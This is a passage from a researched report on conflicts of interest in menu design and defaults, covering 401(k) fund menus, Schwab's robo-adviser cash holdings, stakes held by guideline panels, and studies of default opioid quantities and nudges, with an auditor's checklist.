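The researchers ranked each fund against similar funds by its returns over the previous three years. Among the worst tenth, plans removed 25.5% of outside funds each year, but only 13.7% of the trustee's own. Among the best tenth, they removed about 15% of each. The pattern was similar when the researchers looked only at funds that were the trustee's own in some plans and outside funds in others.

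They also fitted a statistical model that allows for other influences on removal, including a fund's size, fees and volatility. It estimates the odds of removal, which are the chance that a plan drops the fund divided by the chance that it keeps it. For an own fund compared with an otherwise similar outside fund, the result is:

odds for own fund ÷ odds for outside fund = e^(−0.76 + 0.58 × rank)

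Rank runs from 0 for the worst performer to 1 for the best. The ratio is 0.47 at the bottom, 0.63 in the middle and 0.84 at the top, so trustees protected their own funds most when those funds had performed worst. Outside funds in the best tenth were about nine times as likely to be added to a menu as those in the worst tenth, but for the trustees' own funds the difference was only threefold.

Savers could have undone this by putting their money elsewhere, but they didn't. *Are 401(k) Investment Menus Set Solely for Plan Participants?* (2015), a shorter account of the same research, reports that new money flowed into trustees' own funds at a rate 27% higher than into outside funds. Without the flows caused by adding or removing funds, the difference was 8%, so most of the advantage came from changes to the menu. Even the 8% may not reflect savers' free choice, because the researchers couldn't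 see which funds were defaults or which the provider promoted in its training sessions.

### Whether the setter knew better

A fund company could reply that it keeps its struggling funds because it knows them best. It may know, for example, that a weak manager has left or that an investment is about to pay off. A hospital that prefers its own clinic or a vendor that recommends its own product could make the same defence. The defence is reasonable, but if the company does have good private information, the funds it keeps should do well afterwards.

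Pool and colleagues tested this on funds that invested in US shares. Over the next 12 months, trustees' own funds that had stayed on the menu despite records in the worst tenth trailed investments of similar risk and style by 0.33% a month, or about 4% a year. On $20,000 of savings, that is nearly $800 a year. Outside funds kept on the menu despite equally poor records trailed by 0.08% a month, which could have been chance. The gap between the two groups was statistically significant.

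So the companies didn't, on average, know something good about their worst funds. The test can't show whether they were protecting their income or had misplaced faith in their own managers, but savers lost money either way. But across all the trustees' own funds that plans kept, later returns were close to what the funds' risk and style would predict. These funds also tended to have lower fees than others, partly because more of them tracked a market index.

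An auditor could adapt the test to a hospital by listing treatments or services that stayed on the menu despite poor results. If those tied to the menu setter later do worse than untied ones with equally poor past results, the setter probably didn't keep them because of private knowledge that they would improve. The auditor would have to adjust for how ill the patients were, which is harder than adjusting a fund's returns for risk.

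### Other gains in the pension business

Payments are another tie to record, because outside funds may pass part of their fees to the company that keeps a plan's accounts. An auditor who checked only which funds that company owned would class these funds as independent. *Mutual Fund Revenue Sharing in 401(k) Plans* reports that funds that make these payments are more likely to be added to a menu and less likely to be removed. It also reports that plans with these arrangements cost more overall, and that neither lower direct fees nor better returns made up the difference.

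Employers can overrule the fund company, and US law requires them to act solely in the savers' interest. But as Pool and colleagues explain, an employer may pay less to run its plan if it lets the fund company favour its own funds. Fear of lawsuits can widen the menu, because a fund company whose own funds are expensive or specialised can reduce its legal risk by adding outside ones. Liability put an extra scan on the invented hospital's list in the same way.

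A good menu doesn't guarantee good advice either. *Conflicts of Interest among Affiliated Financial Advisors in 401(k) Plans* (Bazley, Cici and Liao, 2025) examines plans that gave savers access to a financial adviser. When the adviser had ties to the company that kept the plan's accounts, savers' risk-adjusted returns fell by 0.21 percentage points in the first year and 0.33 points a year after that, compared with plans without an adviser. Independent advisers had no such effect. The quality of the menus did not change significantly when the affiliated advisers arrived, but savers moved money towards the account-keeper's own funds, and the losses were confined to that part of their savings. Someone tracing a decision-support system should therefore ask who controls the ranking, even when an independent body chose the options.

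### Schwab's automated adviser

Schwab Intelligent Portfolios is a robo-adviser, software that chooses and manages a client's investments. Charles Schwab, a large US brokerage, advertised it as having no advisory or hidden fees. Each portfolio held some cash, which Schwab moved to its own bank. The bank lent the money out and kept the difference between the interest it earned and the interest it paid to clients.

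As an invented example, suppose a client has $10,000 in the program, including $1,000 in cash. If the bank earns 3% on that cash and pays the client 0.5%, it keeps $25 a year. That equals a fee of 0.25% on the whole portfolio, but it wouldn't appear as a fee on a statement. The client may lose more than $25, because the cash could have been in investments with higher returns.

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates investment advisers, charged three Schwab subsidiaries in June 2022. From 2015 to 2018, Schwab had told clients that a "disciplined portfolio construction methodology" determined the amount of cash in their robo-adviser portfolios. According to the SEC's *Schwab Subsidiaries Misled Robo-Adviser Clients about Absence of Hidden Fees* (2022), Schwab's own analyses showed that the cash would leave clients with less money at the same level of risk under most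 market conditions. The agency's head of enforcement said the amount was really "decided by how much money the company wanted to make".

The subsidiaries agreed to pay $187 million, including about $52 million in repaid gains and interest and a $135 million penalty. They neither admitted nor denied the findings, so no court tested them. The official case is still unusually direct evidence of a motive, because it rests on the company's internal analyses as well as the pattern of its advice. Charles Schwab's *Schwab Statement on Settlement With SEC* defended cash as "a key component of any sound investment strategy". Holding some cash can be sensible, but that doesn't explain why a client needed the particular amount Schwab chose.

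If the company fixes a minimum amount of cash before the software chooses the other investments, portfolios with less cash are never on the menu. A client could not have discovered this by checking the software's calculations. The auditor needs to know who set the minimum and which part of the business earns money from it.

The cash holding remains a required part of the program. Charles Schwab's *Schwab Intelligent Portfolios® Sweep Program* gives the interest rate as 3.21% from June 2026. Schwab now sets the rate each month to match the published yield on one of its government money funds, although it can change this method. Other robo-advisers face similar complaints. *Betterment lawsuit just scratches the surface on cash sweep conflicts* (Almazora, 2026) reports on a class action over how Betterment handles clients' cash, and quotes a critic who expects a reckoning across the industry.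 The critic runs Max, a cash-management firm, and so has a commercial interest in where savers keep their cash.

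## How to check the guidelines a menu is built from

In the invented hospital's record, the menu includes surgery but not talking therapy because the hospital's analysts worked from a document by a spine surgeons' society's guideline panel, the committee that writes treatment recommendations for a condition. The society has never seen the hospital's software. The panel had a conflict of interest, meaning a financial or other stake that could sway its judgement. Neither the hospital nor the vendor controls the panel, so an auditor who questions only those two might conclude that nobody had a stake in the choice.

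### From a recommendation to a menu

*Clinical Practice Guidelines*, a manual from the health data standards organisation HL7, describes how a team selects a recommendation, represents it in a structured form, translates it into code, validates the result and packages it for hospitals to install.

If the panel left out an option, the resulting alerts and order sets will probably leave it out too. Validation tests whether the software matches the recommendation, so it won't catch bias in the recommendation itself. The CDC's *Adapting Clinical Guidelines for the Digital Age* aims for translations that are consistent with the guidelines. That is the right aim for an analyst, but it also means that the software will reproduce a panel's bias.

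A language model can take its recommendations from a panel more directly. The ASCO Post's *NCCN Guidelines to Be Integrated Into OpenEvidence's Medical AI Platform* reports that the National Comprehensive Cancer Network (NCCN), which publishes the most widely used cancer guidelines, has licensed them to OpenEvidence, which runs an AI search service for doctors. OpenEvidence now puts the guidelines directly into its answers. A doctor who sees the same drug in an alert, an order set and a chatbot's answer might count three separate recommendations when all of them came from the same panel.

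### How many panel members have ties

Ties to drug companies are common among people who write guidelines. Norris, Holmer and colleagues (2011), in *Conflict of Interest in Clinical Practice Guideline Development*, reviewed 12 studies and found that 56% to 87% of authors had some conflict. In one survey they covered, 7% of authors thought their own ties had influenced their conclusions, while 19% thought ties had influenced their colleagues' recommendations. A later overview, *Doctors’ Conflict-of-Interest; What it Looks Like and What to do About it*, puts the share with conflicts at 45% of 14,764 authors across 37 studies. The share ranged from 6% to 100%, so the average is little help in judging a particular guideline.

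The spread is almost as wide within a single disease. Norris, Holmer and colleagues (2013), in *Conflicts of Interest among Authors of Clinical Practice Guidelines for Glycemic Control*, read the declarations in 13 guidelines on type 2 diabetes. The share of authors with a financial tie ran from 0 to 94%, with a mean of 44%. The researchers also counted ties to companies whose patented drugs the same guideline recommended, and these averaged 30%. Six of the 13 panels show how much the two measures can differ:

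| Organisation | Authors | Any financial tie | Tie to maker of a recommended patented drug | Chair has such a tie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American Diabetes Association | 16 | 94% | 63% | Yes |
| American Association of Clinical Endocrinologists | 23 | 91% | 83% | Three of four co-chairs |
| European Society of Cardiology | 27 | 74% | 0% | No |
| Scottish Intercollegiate Guidelines Network | 11 | 64% | 55% | Yes |
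| American College of Physicians | 14 | 14% | 14% | No |
| NICE (UK) | 27 | 0% | 0% | No |

The European cardiologists had many ties but recommended only metformin, an old drug with no patent. But because the narrower measure starts from the drugs a panel recommended, it misses a member paid by a company that gained when the panel left out a rival's drug.

The organisation behind a panel may take industry money too. Campsall, Colizza and colleagues (2016), in *Financial Relationships between Organizations That Produce Clinical Practice Guidelines and the Biomedical Industry*, examined 95 organisations that had produced 290 guidelines listed in a US government library in 2012. They found that 63% of the organisations received money from drug or device companies, but only four of the 290 guidelines disclosed such a relationship.

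Campsall and colleagues also asked the organisations about their rules. Forty-one said they required most panel members to be free of conflicts, but 25 of these had issued a guideline in which most panel members declared financial ties. Some may have adopted the rule later, since the survey took place a year or more after most of the guidelines appeared, but a written policy is still poor evidence that a past panel was mostly free of conflicts.

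The American Diabetes Association's more recent record is better. Shigeta, Murayama and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of Financial Conflicts of Interest and Quality of Evidence*, checked the association's 2021 standards of care against Open Payments, the US government's register of company payments to doctors. Nine of the 25 authors had declared a financial tie, compared with 15 of 16 in its 2012 guideline. The declarations mostly matched the register, apart from one research payment of over $10,000 that an author hadn't declared.

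The association asked authors only about payments in the previous year. Eight had received payments in that year, and 12 had received them over three years. Ten of the 25 weren't US physicians, so the register didn't cover them.

Guideline writers often declare their ties to companies inaccurately. Relias Media's *Conflicts of Interest Are Prevalent in Clinical Guidelines* summarises a study of 270 US doctors who wrote guidelines published in 2020. Only 72 had declared their ties accurately, and 37% had declared nothing although companies had paid them. In Canada, *Reporting of financial conflicts of interest in clinical practice guidelines* (Shnier, Lexchin and colleagues, 2016) found 48 authors who had worked on more than one guideline. Twenty of them made different declarations on different guidelines, though some may have gained new ties in between or been asked different questions.

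### Whether ties change recommendations

*Association between conflicts of interest and favourable recommendations in clinical guidelines* (Nejstgaard, Bero and colleagues, 2020) pooled four studies covering 86 guidelines. Guidelines with financial conflicts of interest were 1.26 times as likely to recommend the drug or device in question as those without. At that rate, someone who read nine conflicted guidelines instead of nine unconflicted ones would find about one more favourable recommendation.

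The 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of values that fit the data, runs from 0.93 to 1.69. Conflicted guidelines could therefore be anywhere from 7% less likely to 69% more likely to favour a product. When the researchers added editorials, review articles and reports from drug advisory committees, the estimate was again 1.26, with a narrower interval of 1.09 to 1.44. That interval excludes "no difference", but the researchers hadn't planned this analysis, and most of the added documents weren't guidelines. In 17,816 individual votes on advisory committees, members with conflicts were 1.14 times as likely to vote for approval as members without them, with an interval of 1.07 to 1.21.

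Fifteen of the review's 21 studies had a serious weakness, because they compared documents that differed in more than their authors' ties, such as which cancer drugs they covered. If companies with better drugs hire more advisers, conflicted panels will make more favourable recommendations even if nobody is biased. The review found no difference between panels where most members had ties and panels where a minority did, but it had little data on this and none on whether a conflicted chair matters more than other members.

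The diabetes study found no significant link between authors' ties and the drugs they recommended. This is weak evidence of fairness, partly because the study covered only 13 guidelines. Norris and colleagues also counted a drug as recommended if the panel considered it suitable for any group of patients, however small. Their data therefore couldn't show whether a panel had promoted a drug from last resort to first choice.

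Researchers have also studied whether stricter conflict-of-interest rules go with different advice. Campsall and colleagues counted how many of 18 conflict-of-interest procedures each organisation used. With each additional procedure, an organisation's guidelines contained 9% fewer positive recommendations for patented products and 32% more negative ones. *ENGINE*, a paper on the future of hernia guidelines, reports that strong recommendations in another guideline fell from 27% of the total to 5% between two editions, the second of which was written under tighter conflict rules. Both results are consistent with ties influencing panels. But organisations with more procedures also wrote less about patented products overall, so they may have covered different topics, and new evidence may have emerged between the two editions.

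A modest bias towards recommending products is more likely than not. None of these studies can show whether a particular panel was biased, so an auditor would need to look more closely at that panel's history.

### Eli Lilly and the sepsis guidelines

US regulators approved Xigris, Eli Lilly's drug for severe sepsis, in 2001. A large trial had found that it improved survival, but half of the regulator's advisory panel wanted a second trial before approval. The regulator restricted the drug to patients at high risk of death. One treatment cost $6,800, according to the Sun Journal, and early sales were far below predictions.

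Lilly then hired a public relations firm. KPBS's *Report Lilly Promoted Drug Under False Pretenses* (2006) gives the account of Robert Danner, a government infectious-disease expert speaking as a private citizen. He said the firm came up with the message that the drug's price was forcing doctors to ration it. He also said a new ethics task force used $2 million from Lilly to spread that message.

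The marketing programme also included the Surviving Sepsis Campaign, in which doctors set out to raise awareness of sepsis and write treatment guidelines. Eichacker and Natanson (2008), in *Medical Guidelines and Performance Measures*, report that Lilly provided more than 90% of the money for its first two phases and that many participants had ties to the company. The guidelines appeared in March 2004 and gave Xigris one of the highest ratings. The campaign then grouped some of its recommendations into "bundles", lists of treatments used to judge how well a hospital cares for sepsis patients, and included Xigris in one. A bundle resembles an order set, except that a hospital may get a poor score for leaving out a treatment.

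Eichacker and Natanson, who had first raised the matter with Danner in *Surviving sepsis* (2006), had two main complaints about the science. The panel's grading system accounted for the type of evidence for a drug but not how much experts disputed it. And a supplement published eight months after the guidelines omitted new trial data that cast further doubt on the drug's benefit and confirmed that it could cause serious bleeding. At least 11 medical groups endorsed the guidelines, but the Infectious Diseases Society of America did not.

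Lilly replied that it was "proper" to fund the campaign, that the grants were no secret, and that it had no role in the content, according to MM+M, a trade publication on medical marketing. The critics had a history with Xigris too, since Eichacker had voted against approving it while advising the regulator. None of these accounts describes Lilly dictating a recommendation. It had less need to, because it funded the campaign and already had ties to many of the people in it.

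Despite the high rating, the drug's sales in the first half of 2006 were $98 million, 16% lower than a year earlier. Lilly withdrew Xigris in October 2011, after another trial failed to show that it saved lives. The panel couldn't have known that result in 2004, but the call for a second trial was already on record.

### Weight-loss drugs for children

A similar dispute is under way over childhood obesity. In January 2023 the American Academy of Pediatrics recommended that doctors offer weight-loss drugs to patients aged 12 and over, and allowed their use from the age of eight. Laura Schmidt and colleagues report in *Caution is prescribed for American Academy of Paediatrics’ guidelines on weight loss* (2025) that the academy had accepted about $2 million since 2012 from companies developing GLP-1 drugs, the class that includes semaglutide (Ozempic and Wegovy).

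Lin (2025), in *Do Pharmaceutical Conflicts of Interest Compromise the AAP Guideline on Childhood Obesity?*, reports that from 2017 to 2023, three of the guideline's authors and one author of the evidence review each received between $2,750 and $46,000 from drug companies. Five other authors received smaller amounts. Lin also notes that only five of the 27 trials available to the panel reported results beyond six months.

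The US Preventive Services Task Force considered the same question and recommended only intensive behavioural programmes, because it found too little evidence about the harms of long-term drug treatment in children. The academy could still be right. Lin cites a 2020 review in which diet and exercise programmes made no significant difference to teenagers' body mass index, so a menu without drugs could also fail patients.

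According to Axios' *Weight-loss drug use in kids surged after doctors' recommendation* (2025), prescriptions of GLP-1 drugs for weight management at ages 8 to 17 rose by 65% immediately after the guideline and by another 5% a month after that. Some of the jump may have come from the regulator's approval of semaglutide for teenagers a few weeks earlier. Use remained low, with fewer than 10% of young patients taking any anti-obesity drug.

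### The case for experts with ties

Companies and guideline panels look for the same experts. Between 2013 and 2022, 57% of US physicians received at least one industry payment, as did 74% of blood and cancer specialists. A panel that excluded everyone who had received a payment might have few members who had used the newest drugs.

That is a good reason to hear from such experts, but they don't need a vote. Under the American College of Physicians' *Conflicts of Interest Management* (2026), a committee member with research grants and several publications on osteoporosis may join the discussion of that disease but may not write or vote on the recommendations. None of the 27 members of NICE's panel declared any ties, although the panel had only one drug to assess.

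A second defence is that an association doesn't show cause. A doctor may admire a drug first and advise its maker later, in which case the payment changed nothing. Lin mentions the argument that the obesity panel would probably have reached the same conclusions without the money. That may well be true of many individuals. But a panel of a drug's admirers will lean towards that drug whether or not the money influenced them, and so will a hospital menu built from their guideline.

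Non-financial interests can also matter. Nejstgaard and colleagues include a study of 12 breast-screening guidelines, in which panels with a radiologist were 2.10 times as likely to recommend routine screening as panels without one. The confidence interval, from 0.92 to 4.77, is too wide to tell whether the two are linked. Radiologists' interest is also partly financial, because they often earn some of their income from screening.

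Nejstgaard and colleagues warn against treating every belief as a conflict of interest, since no researcher is free of preconceptions. It makes more sense to choose panel members whose beliefs differ. A back-pain panel could include a surgeon, a physiotherapist, a psychologist and a specialist in research methods, whose opinions would partly offset one another. Four members paid by the same drug company would instead be biased in the same direction.

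### Rules for panel membership

Some organisations limit how much money guideline panellists can take from companies. *Trends in enforcement of National Comprehensive Cancer Network financial conflict of interest* gives the NCCN's limits as $20,000 a year from any one company and $50,000 from all companies together. Consulting and speaking fees count, but research funding and free meals don't. A panellist could therefore stay on the panel with $19,000 in fees from each of two companies, or with a $500,000 research grant, but not with $15,000 in fees from each of four companies.

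Other organisers grade financial ties by type. Those behind a 2026 German eczema guideline, *Update of the evidence- and consensus-based S3 guideline on atopic dermatitis*, rated up to €1,500 a year for sponsored lectures or writing as a low conflict, paid advisory work of any value as moderate, and owning any shares as high. In all but one chapter, they counted only the votes of experts with low or no conflicts. This is stricter than the American limit, because a single paid advisory job is enough to exclude an expert's vote.

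The chair needs a separate rule, because a chair may be able to pick members who already favour a certain outcome. *Reporting of conflicts of interest and of sponsorship of guidelines in anaesthesiology* (Wyssa, Tramèr and Elia, 2019) summarises the usual advice, which is to choose a chair without conflicts and, where that is impossible, to add a neutral methods specialist as co-chair. Only seven of the 110 guidelines in the study gave any description of what the panel did about conflicts.

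Some panels also accept industry funding for the guideline itself, though Eichacker and Natanson want them to work without it. Four drug companies, including Lilly, paid for *Clinical practice guideline for psoriasis management in Latin America*, which includes a statement that the funders had no influence on it. Lilly gave much the same assurance about sepsis guidelines. Readers cannot check either assurance from the statement alone.

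### A checklist for auditors

An auditor can do most of these checks from public documents. The same checks apply to an alert, an order set or a guideline that a chatbot cites.

1. **Find the exact guideline.** Record its edition and date, who paid for it, and who chose it for the software. A seller could gain simply by choosing the most favourable of several guidelines.

2. **Compare declarations with a payment register.** In the United States, search Open Payments for every author and go back at least three years before publication. Before 2021 the register left out nurse practitioners and physician assistants, and it doesn't cover doctors abroad. A missing declaration isn't a sign of independence. *Underreporting of conflicts of interest in clinical practice guidelines* found conflicts among 53% of the authors of 45 Danish guidelines, only one of which included a statement about them.

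3. **Check the chair, then the share of members with ties.** Count ties to the makers of recommended drugs, and separately those to makers of rival products that the panel left out. Find out who actually voted, because a conflicted member who only gave advice is less of a concern. Note the members' specialties as well.

4. **Read the evidence grade for each recommendation on the menu.** Shigeta and colleagues found that 97 of the 471 recommendations in the 2021 diabetes standards rested on expert opinion, which leaves the most room for members' interests. A high grade isn't a guarantee, as the one for Xigris shows, so look for published criticism of the main trials too.

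5. **Compare the guideline with one from an unconflicted body.** List the options that appear in only one of them, and read the reasons each panel gives. For childhood obesity, an auditor would set the academy's recommendations beside those of the Preventive Services Task Force and find the drugs on only one list. If both guidelines agree, check whether they rely on the same company-funded trials, because then the second adds little.

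6. **Decide what to do about the software.** Cochrane's *Conflicts of interest and recommendations in clinical guidelines, advisory committee reports* advises doctors and other decision-makers to rely mainly on guidelines whose authors have no financial conflicts, and to read others with caution. A hospital with no such guideline to turn to can still untick a disputed drug in its order set, add the alternatives that the other panel listed, and set a date to review the choice.

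## How far defaults and menus move clinicians' choices

Unticking a disputed drug in an order set is worth a hospital's time only if the preset tick affects what doctors order. Researchers have often tested whether defaults have this effect by using the preset quantity on opioid prescriptions. A hospital can easily change that number, and its record system logs what each doctor then prescribes.

### Preset opioid quantities

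Suppose a hospital's doctors write 1,000 opioid prescriptions. They keep the preset quantity on 40% of them, and the others average 15 tablets whatever the preset is. Then:

mean tablets = (share kept × preset) + (share changed × average of the others)

A preset of 30 gives an average of 0.4 × 30 + 0.6 × 15 = 21 tablets per prescription, and a preset of 10 gives 13. The lower preset saves eight tablets per prescription, or 8,000 in all, even though every doctor could type another number.

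The figures are invented, and the calculation assumes that the doctors who kept the preset would have kept any preset, but some of them may have wanted that number anyway. In 2015, two emergency departments in Philadelphia replaced a record system in which doctors typed the quantity with one that listed 10 tablets first and 20 second. Delgado, Shofer and colleagues (2018), in *Association between Electronic Medical Record Implementation of Default Opioid Prescription Quantities*, examined 3,264 prescriptions for one common opioid before and after the switch. The share for exactly 10 tablets rose from 20.6% to 43.3%, so the share without any preset was already nearly half the later one.

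The average number of tablets did not change. Doctors in these departments already prescribed small quantities, and the preset replaced some smaller prescriptions as well as larger ones. The share below 10 tablets fell by 5 percentage points. Doctors who looked up other quantities in the database saw a second preset of 28 tablets. Half of the prescriptions above 20 tablets were for exactly 28, up from 4%.

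Juan Carlos Montoy and colleagues ran a randomised test at two California emergency departments. For four weeks at a time, they randomly set the default quantity for each opioid to 5, 10 or 15 tablets, or left it blank, without telling the staff. HCPLive's *Altering EHR Settings Reduces Amount of Prescribed Opioids* (2020) reports that across 4,320 prescriptions, each extra tablet in the default was associated with 0.19 more tablets prescribed, or 0.08 more after adjusting for other factors. One likely reason for the drop is that the data included weeks with the old defaults, which NEJM Clinician gives as 12 tablets at one hospital and 20 at the other, so part of the apparent effect of a high default may have been a difference between the hospitals.

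In the invented hospital, each extra tablet in the preset adds 0.40 to the average prescription. Montoy's figures give much smaller savings for the same cut from 30 to 10, although the experiment did not test a preset as high as 30:

| Basis | Extra tablets prescribed per tablet of preset | Tablets saved in 1,000 prescriptions |
|---|---|---|
| Invented example | 0.40 | 8,000 |
| Montoy, unadjusted | 0.19 | 3,800 |
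| Montoy, adjusted | 0.08 | 1,600 |

Bachhuber, Nash and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of Changing Electronic Health Record Opioid Analgesic Dispense Quantity Defaults*, randomised 32 primary care clinics and four emergency departments in the Bronx. Half of the sites got a preset of 10 tablets, replacing one that was usually 30 or blank. The study covered 21,331 patients with new opioid prescriptions. The share of prescriptions for 10 tablets or fewer rose from 38.3% to 54.1% at the sites with the new preset, and from 28.4% to 36.0% at the sites where the form stayed the same. After adjustment, the preset accounted for an increase of 7.6 percentage points, about half of what a simple before-and-after comparison would have shown.

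The researchers' estimate of 2.1 fewer tablets per prescription is less secure. Before adjustment, the average fell less at the sites with the new preset (6.9 tablets) than at the others (10.4), so the result depends on how they allowed for differences between sites, prescribers and patients. Overall, patients at the preset sites were no more likely to need another opioid prescription within 30 days. But among patients who got the most tightly controlled opioids, the preset raised repeat prescriptions by 4.8 percentage points and emergency visits by 1.7 points, relative to its effect on patients who got other opioids.

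### Why the same preset has different effects

*Implementing Electronic Health Record Default Settings to Reduce Opioid Overprescribing* describes a pilot of a 15-pill preset at two sites, covering 6,390 prescriptions. The share of prescriptions for 15 pills rose from 15.9% to 37.2% at one site and from 4.1% to 7.2% at the other, where the change could have been due to chance. The largest effect comes from *Association Between Default Number of Opioid Doses in Electronic Health Record Systems* (Chua, Thorne and colleagues, 2022), which studied 237 teenagers and young adults who had their tonsils out. Cutting the preset from 30 doses to 12 was associated with a 46-point shift in prescribing compared with controls. This was not a randomised trial, and surgeons who perform one routine operation may have less reason to vary the quantity than emergency doctors do.

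Two common explanations for these effects are effort, because changing the number takes extra clicks, and implied endorsement, because a doctor may read the number as the hospital's advice. *A meta-analytic cognitive framework of nudge and sludge* classes defaults under effort. Chua, Thorne and colleagues (2023), in *Surgeons’ Perspectives on Changing the Default Number of Doses for Opioid Prescriptions*, interviewed 16 surgeons and trainees after the tonsillectomy preset changed. None reported noticing, which fits either effort or inattention. Someone who hasn't noticed the change can't have read it as advice, though they may trust whatever number the form contains. A note explaining where the number came from could help doctors who read the number as advice, but not those who never look at it.

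Presets can influence prescribing for years. *The persistent benefits of decreasing default pill counts for postoperative narcotic prescriptions* (Coppersmith, Sznol and colleagues, 2024) reports that after seven hospitals cut their preset from 30 pills to 12 in 2017, the benefits lasted through 2021. But a preset can also be too low. Consultant360, a medical news site, reports that refills rose modestly after a hospital system cut its preset by a third in January 2023. This suggests that some patients had received too little.

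Leaving the quantity field blank doesn't have a predictable effect either. Delgado and colleagues mention an emergency department where prescribed quantities rose after a 15-tablet default was removed. Lord, Walker and colleagues (2026), in *Reduction in Opioid Prescribing After Removal of Electronic Health Record Defaults*, found that opioid prescribing fell at a hospital in Memphis. Perhaps doctors return to their usual quantities when the field is blank, in which case the effect depends on whether those quantities are higher or lower than the old default.

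### Generic drugs and shorter lists

The best-known success for defaults in medicine is in prescribing generic drugs, which contain the same active ingredient as a brand-name drug and usually cost less. In an early version of this default, a doctor who searched for a brand saw only the generic equivalents. *The effectiveness of behavioral economics-informed interventions on physician behavioral change* reports a 2015 study by Patel and colleagues of 255 physicians, 51 of them in a comparison group. Relative to that group, generic prescribing rose by 10.5 percentage points more for beta blockers, which are heart drugs, and by 4 points more for statins. For a class of stomach drugs, the difference was 2.1 points, with a confidence interval that included zero.

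Patel and colleagues later studied a stronger version, in which the pharmacy supplied the generic unless the doctor opted out. The share of generic prescriptions rose from 75.3% to 98.4%. This figure is a poor guide to other defaults, because few doctors have a medical reason to insist on a brand-name drug. More doctors will have their own view when a default replaces exercise with an opioid, or one quantity with another.

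Shortening an order set can also have a large effect. Munigala and colleagues (2018) studied a hospital emergency department that kept only one urine test in its order set, a basic analysis followed by microscopy when needed. Urine cultures fell by 46.6% (confidence interval 15.6% to 66.2%). The study had no comparison group, so the interval does not account for other changes at the hospital. It still directly measured how ordering changed after options were removed, and if a committee removed a useful test, orders for it might fall by a similar amount.

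Reviewers disagree about how reliably changing defaults and menus shifts clinicians' choices. Briana Last and colleagues, whose review Penn LDI summarises, found that the most effective nudges for clinicians often changed a default or reduced the decision to a few choices. A nudge changes how people see their options but leaves them free to choose any of them. *Effectiveness of clinician-directed default nudges*, a 2025 review, found only six randomised trials of defaults meant to reduce overuse. Presetting fewer imaging sessions during palliative radiotherapy probably cut unnecessary scans by a lot, but the effects on opioids, antibiotics and risky drugs for older patients were inconsistent or unclear. For 10-tablet opioid presets, the pooled estimate was a drop of 14.3 percentage points in large packs. The confidence interval ran from a drop of 51.4 points to a rise of 22.9, so the trials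 together can't establish whether the presets reduced or increased large packs.

### Adding another drug

A menu setter can also influence a choice by adding an option. In 1995, Donald Redelmeier and Eldar Shafir asked doctors about a patient with hip arthritis who was due to see a surgeon. When doctors could add one new drug to the referral, 47% did. When they could add either of two drugs, only 28% added one. A second drug might reasonably lead some doctors to prescribe it instead of the first, but it isn't a good reason to prescribe neither. Redelmeier and Shafir attributed the result to the difficulty of choosing between the two drugs, which doctors avoided by keeping the existing plan.

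Roswarski and Murray failed to reproduce that result in 2006, and Altinger, Maher and colleagues (2025) found the reverse in *Multiple Suggested Care Alternatives and Decision-Making of Primary Care Physicians*. They gave 402 US primary care doctors an updated version of the hip case and a new case about chronic low back pain. In the back-pain case, the doctor starts to renew a three-day supply of an opioid, and an alert suggests one or more anti-inflammatories instead. The share of doctors who switched was 30.5% when the alert listed one anti-inflammatory and 55.2% when it listed two. A third and fourth made no further difference. In the hip case, listing a second drug raised the share of doctors who added a drug from 57.5% to 67.8%.

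Some of the increase could come from doctors who clicked without much thought. Doctors choosing at random would switch half the time when offered the opioid and one alternative, and two-thirds of the time when offered the opioid and two alternatives. That 17-point rise could explain all of the 10-point rise in the hip case, but only part of the 25-point rise in the back-pain case.

The two groups also differed more than randomised groups should, with women making up 58% of the doctors who saw one alternative and 41% of those who saw more. The researchers had excluded 49 people after randomisation for rushing or failing attention checks, which may have upset the balance. Because all the alternatives were similar anti-inflammatories, we can't predict from this trial what happens when a menu gains a different kind of treatment, such as exercise.

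Together, these studies give designers little reason to hide acceptable alternatives for fear that doctors will give up and keep the old plan, but they don't show that adding options is harmless. In 1999, Janet Schwartz and Gretchen Chapman reported another effect in doctors' drug choices, which psychologists call the attraction effect. Suppose one drug relieves pain better and another is easier on the stomach. Adding a third drug that is slightly worse than the first on both counts makes the first look good by comparison, so more doctors choose it. *Medical rationing choices of laypeople and clinicians are often illogical* extends the research to choices between patients and finds that clinicians, like laypeople, often contradict their own stated preferences.

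An auditor who looks only for missing options would overlook this kind of decoy, because the best option is still on the list and the menu loss is therefore zero.

### Dividing the list into groups

Clinicians can also make different choices when a screen groups the same treatments differently. Tannenbaum and colleagues sent primary care clinicians seven descriptions of patients with respiratory infections, and 84 clinicians replied. For patients who didn't need antibiotics, one version of the menu listed over-the-counter remedies on separate lines and put the prescription drugs together on one line. The other version listed the prescription drugs separately and put the over-the-counter remedies together. For patients who did need an antibiotic, the researchers varied the grouping in the same way between narrow-spectrum drugs, which act on fewer kinds of bacteria, and broad-spectrum drugs,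 which act on more.

Clinicians chose the more aggressive treatments 11.5 percentage points less often when these were grouped on one line than when they were listed separately. The confidence interval runs from 2.9 to 20.1 points, and the patients were fictional, so the size of the effect in practice is uncertain. The proposed explanation is that people tend to spread their choices across the groups they see. If a screen has one line each for exercise, heat, an anti-inflammatory and "opioids", opioids take up one line out of four. If it lists five opioids separately, they take up five lines out of eight. Few doctors pick lines at random, but a long list of opioids may lead them to think that opioids are the usual treatment.

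Altinger and colleagues suggest that the longer list of anti-inflammatories in their trial may also have looked like a recommendation. That fits the jump from one alternative to two, but it doesn't explain why four worked no better than two.

### The dispute over nudges

In 2022, Mertens and colleagues combined more than 200 studies of nudges and found an average effect of 0.43 standard deviations. At that size, about 67% of people who were nudged would score above the average person who wasn't. But journals are more likely to publish studies that find an effect, which inflates such averages. *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias* (Maier, Bartoš and colleagues, 2022) reanalysed the data with a method that estimates how many weak results are missing. The average fell to 0.04, which lowers the 67% to about 52%.

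Maier and colleagues found the data about equally likely whether or not nudges as a whole have an average effect. This is a lack of evidence, not proof that nudges fail, though the title is easy to misread that way. For the category that includes defaults, the estimate fell from 0.58 to 0.12, with a range from zero to 0.43, and they called the evidence undecided. When they kept only the most precise result from each study, the estimate was 0.23, with weak evidence of a real effect. They also found large differences between studies, so some nudges may work even if the average one does little.

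Szaszi, Higney and colleagues (2022), in *No reason to expect large and consistent effects of nudge interventions*, make that variation their main objection to the original analysis. Nudges also appear to have smaller effects outside universities. In a comparison cited in *The Power and Peril of Precise vs. Round Health Message Interventions*, the average impact was 8.7% for nudges in academic journals and 1.4% for those run by government and private "nudge units".

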